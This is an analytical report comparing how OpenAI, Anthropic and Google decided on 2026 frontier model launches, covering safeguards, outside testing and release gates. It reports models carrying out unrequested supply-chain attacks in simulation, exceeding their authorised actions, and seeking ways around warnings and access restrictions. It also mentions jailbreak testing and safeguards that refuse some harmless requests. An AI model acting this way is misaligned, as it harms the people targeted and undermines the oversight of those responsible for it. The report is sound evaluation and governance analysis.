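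Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Accepting these interruptions is modest evidence that OpenAI preferred caution to convenience at launch. OpenAI said it would adjust the safeguards to reduce interruptions, but each adjustment could also let through more harmful activity. Loosened safeguards therefore need a new check as much as stronger models do.

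### Approval, outside tests and later changes

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) made a recommendation on Astra, and OpenAI's leadership approved the launch. It is not public whether anyone objected and was overruled, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee considered using its power to halt the release.

Astra was tested independently. Irregular, the security firm that saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, had it attempt 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model was given an objective but no planted flaw or predefined route, which makes the test closer to a real attack than an ordinary exercise is.

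SecureBio tested the safeguards against biological misuse. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users do not get. Its internal attackers could also read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, and they found new jailbreaks. The four firms' clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. All four had worked with OpenAI before, so they knew its systems well but also had a continuing business relationship with it. OpenAI has not publicly said that a bad result from any of these testers would have stopped the launch.

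OpenAI also promises a fresh check after changes and, at least according to its published documents, carries it out. On September 22 it rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High, not Critical, in cybersecurity and gave them the previous generation's safeguards. It skipped separate tests for the Critical level in biology for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier biology tests. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Such agents significantly change how people use a model, even if the model is the same.

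### The UK institute's test of Astra

On September 28, 25 days after the rollout began, the UK AI Security Institute reported a result that fits poorly with OpenAI's account of Astra's alignment. The institute gave the model tasks in a simulated world that included the maintainers of open-source software that many other products rely on. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

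The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and the whole attack took place in simulation. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what the released product does. With the classifiers on, OpenAI might have blocked many or all of these attacks.

The result still matters for the launch decision because OpenAI described alignment as its main protection against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. The institute tested alignment on its own, and Astra did more than four times worse than its predecessor. Astra had done better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests of whether models respect security restrictions.

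Both sets of results could be correct. The institute counted completed attacks, and completing one takes skill as well as willingness. If GPT-5.6 Sol tried just as often but usually failed, it would score lower without being better behaved. OpenAI's tests may also have covered situations closer to those in Astra's training. Either way, the results don't show that the new model is better aligned than the last one in every setting.

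Under OpenAI's framework, if the company finds reasonable evidence after a launch that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it must check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The September 1 standard required a very high level of alignment in addition to monitoring, and a test without the classifiers bears directly on the alignment requirement, although OpenAI could argue that such a test doesn't trigger the review because it didn't cover the full set of safeguards.

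### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the release, according to Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI said it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Of the four decisions, this is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model before the public could use it. The developer followed the default of no launch, at least for this model. It has not made public which criterion the model failed.

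Before the decision, OpenAI already had at least three written rules that might have applied. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before release, and for a model at Astra's level these must cover unauthorised actions by the model itself. Alignment evaluations that could block internal use of Astra models were in place by early September. After the GPT-4o episode in 2025, OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. But none of the three rules has a published pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a score that OpenAI had set in advance or whether its leaders saw the results and judged them too poor.

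In one of OpenAI's tests, a model met a warning or an access restriction during office work and was supposed to respect it. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stakes in this test were mostly low, and OpenAI released Astra anyway, so on September 3 it accepted some failure to respect limits. GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse than Astra and missed a fixed standard, or OpenAI may have tightened its standard under pressure during September. If OpenAI had published its pass mark, readers could tell which explanation is right.

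Who made the decision is also not public. It would be strong evidence of an independent veto if the Safety and Security Committee had halted the release against the chief executive's wishes, but if the chief executive made the decision, it would show good judgement by one person who could decide differently next time. Caution was also easier because OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models after the incident of September 20 and its agents' behaviour was already under public scrutiny.

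The framework would require a later version of GPT-6.1 to go through the process again if existing reports did not cover its risks. OpenAI has not published the conditions the model must meet before it can return, though an engineering record of a failed review would normally include them.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic published a joint system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Version 3.3 of its policy applied to this launch, since version 3.4 took effect a month later. The changes in version 3.4 mainly concerned Risk Reports and the threshold for automated research, and probably left the rules for a single launch much the same.

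Anthropic found that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could give well-resourced attackers significant help with chemical and biological weapons. Its most important judgement was that the model had nevertheless not crossed the upper threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons.

The two findings are compatible, because a model could save a well-funded team months of work and still not replace the world-leading specialist the threshold describes. But a team with a very helpful model might manage with a less exceptional specialist, so applying the threshold depends heavily on expert judgement.

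Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold in May, at most 39 days before it published the card, which makes the judgement harder to assess. It could well have been testing the models by then, since developers normally test for weeks before a release. Outsiders would need to know whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording. Anthropic did have a written criterion before launch, but it is not publicly known whether the company settled the wording before seeing the results.

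Crossing the threshold would also have had less effect than at OpenAI, because Anthropic's thresholds are now mostly reporting criteria. Anthropic therefore does not promise to withhold a model like Mythos 5 by default, although it could still have chosen to wait.

Each version's remaining risk depends on its safeguards and who can use it. The two versions had different safeguards, so one safety conclusion could not cover both. Readers of the joint card need to check which version each claim about safeguards refers to.

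A suspension of about 18 days followed the launch. A frontier model can therefore be unavailable for weeks after its release, which would be important if a serious flaw appeared. The suspension is not evidence of a working release gate, because a gate acts before anyone has access. It would show that the developer still applies its criteria after launch if the developer withdrew the model because of its own safety finding, but a withdrawal forced by an outside authority or a technical fault would not test the developer's willingness to stop.

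Restoring a suspended model matters just as much for a gate, but the policy has no specific rule for it. If the model's capabilities have not changed, Anthropic does not have to publish a new analysis before restoring it. Under the policy, Anthropic therefore does not commit to a new check before restoration, though it may have carried one out.

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had to approve the launch if it counted as a "relevant" deployment, as a new flagship surely should. Anthropic promises that approval, but it doesn't promise an outside review of individual launches or a signed waiver if the model misses a recommended standard.

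### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and restricted initial access. Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published on April 17, was probably still in force. If so, Google had written down its capability levels more than five months before the launch.

Google also published an assessment of the model under the framework, as it had done for Gemini 3 Pro. These assessments show scope and the capability part of the record in practice. Whether the governance function has to approve the launch depends on whether the model has reached a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) or a Critical Capability Level (CCL), so that is the finding to look for first.

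Most of the missing information concerns the launch decision. Google has not disclosed which person or body acts as the governance function, whether anyone objected, or how much remaining risk it considers acceptable. Even an accurate assessment of what Argon can do may not let readers judge whether the people who approved it were independent of the product team. Google also has not disclosed whether anyone could veto the launch or whether the internal reviewers were independent.

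Restricting access can be a safeguard, because a few known customers are easier to monitor than millions of anonymous users. But an estimate of the remaining risk then applies only to those customers. If Argon has reached none of the capability levels, Google could still release the same model to everyone without another assessment.

Companies also restrict early access for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or wanting to serve large customers first. Google's restriction is therefore weak evidence of a blocking criterion unless the company links it to a particular risk and states what would allow wider access. OpenAI made that link more clearly for Astra by limiting specific cyber skills to verified users and publishing how much the restriction changed the model's behaviour.

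### The four cases compared

"Not promised" means that the company's policy has no such requirement for a launch of this kind.

| Feature | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defined scope | Shown: OpenAI assessed all three tracked areas | Promised: the framework covers every frontier model planned for release | Promised: a separate analysis if "significantly more capable" | Shown: Google published an assessment |
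| Criteria written before the results | Shown for the capability threshold; not public for the safeguard standard | Not public which criterion failed | Threshold shown, but reworded in May; not public whether before the results | Promised: capability levels from April, but no standard for "acceptable" risk |
| Default of no launch | Promised, and partly shown in August | Shown: OpenAI held back the October release | Not promised | Promised if the model has reached a TCL or CCL |
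| Named person with a veto | Promised for a board committee; its role in this launch is not public | Not public who decided | Promised: the RSO, for "relevant" deployments | Not public |
| Override with a signed waiver | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Independent reviewers | Shown: several outside testers, without a veto | Not public | Not promised for a single launch | Not public |
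| Record of the decision | Shown in part: a detailed card, but no names or objections | Not public beyond a brief explanation | Shown in part: a joint system card | Shown in part: an assessment, but no named approver |
| Fresh check after changes | Promised, and shown for later products | Promised for a new version | Not promised for the return after the suspension | Promised if capabilities grow materially |
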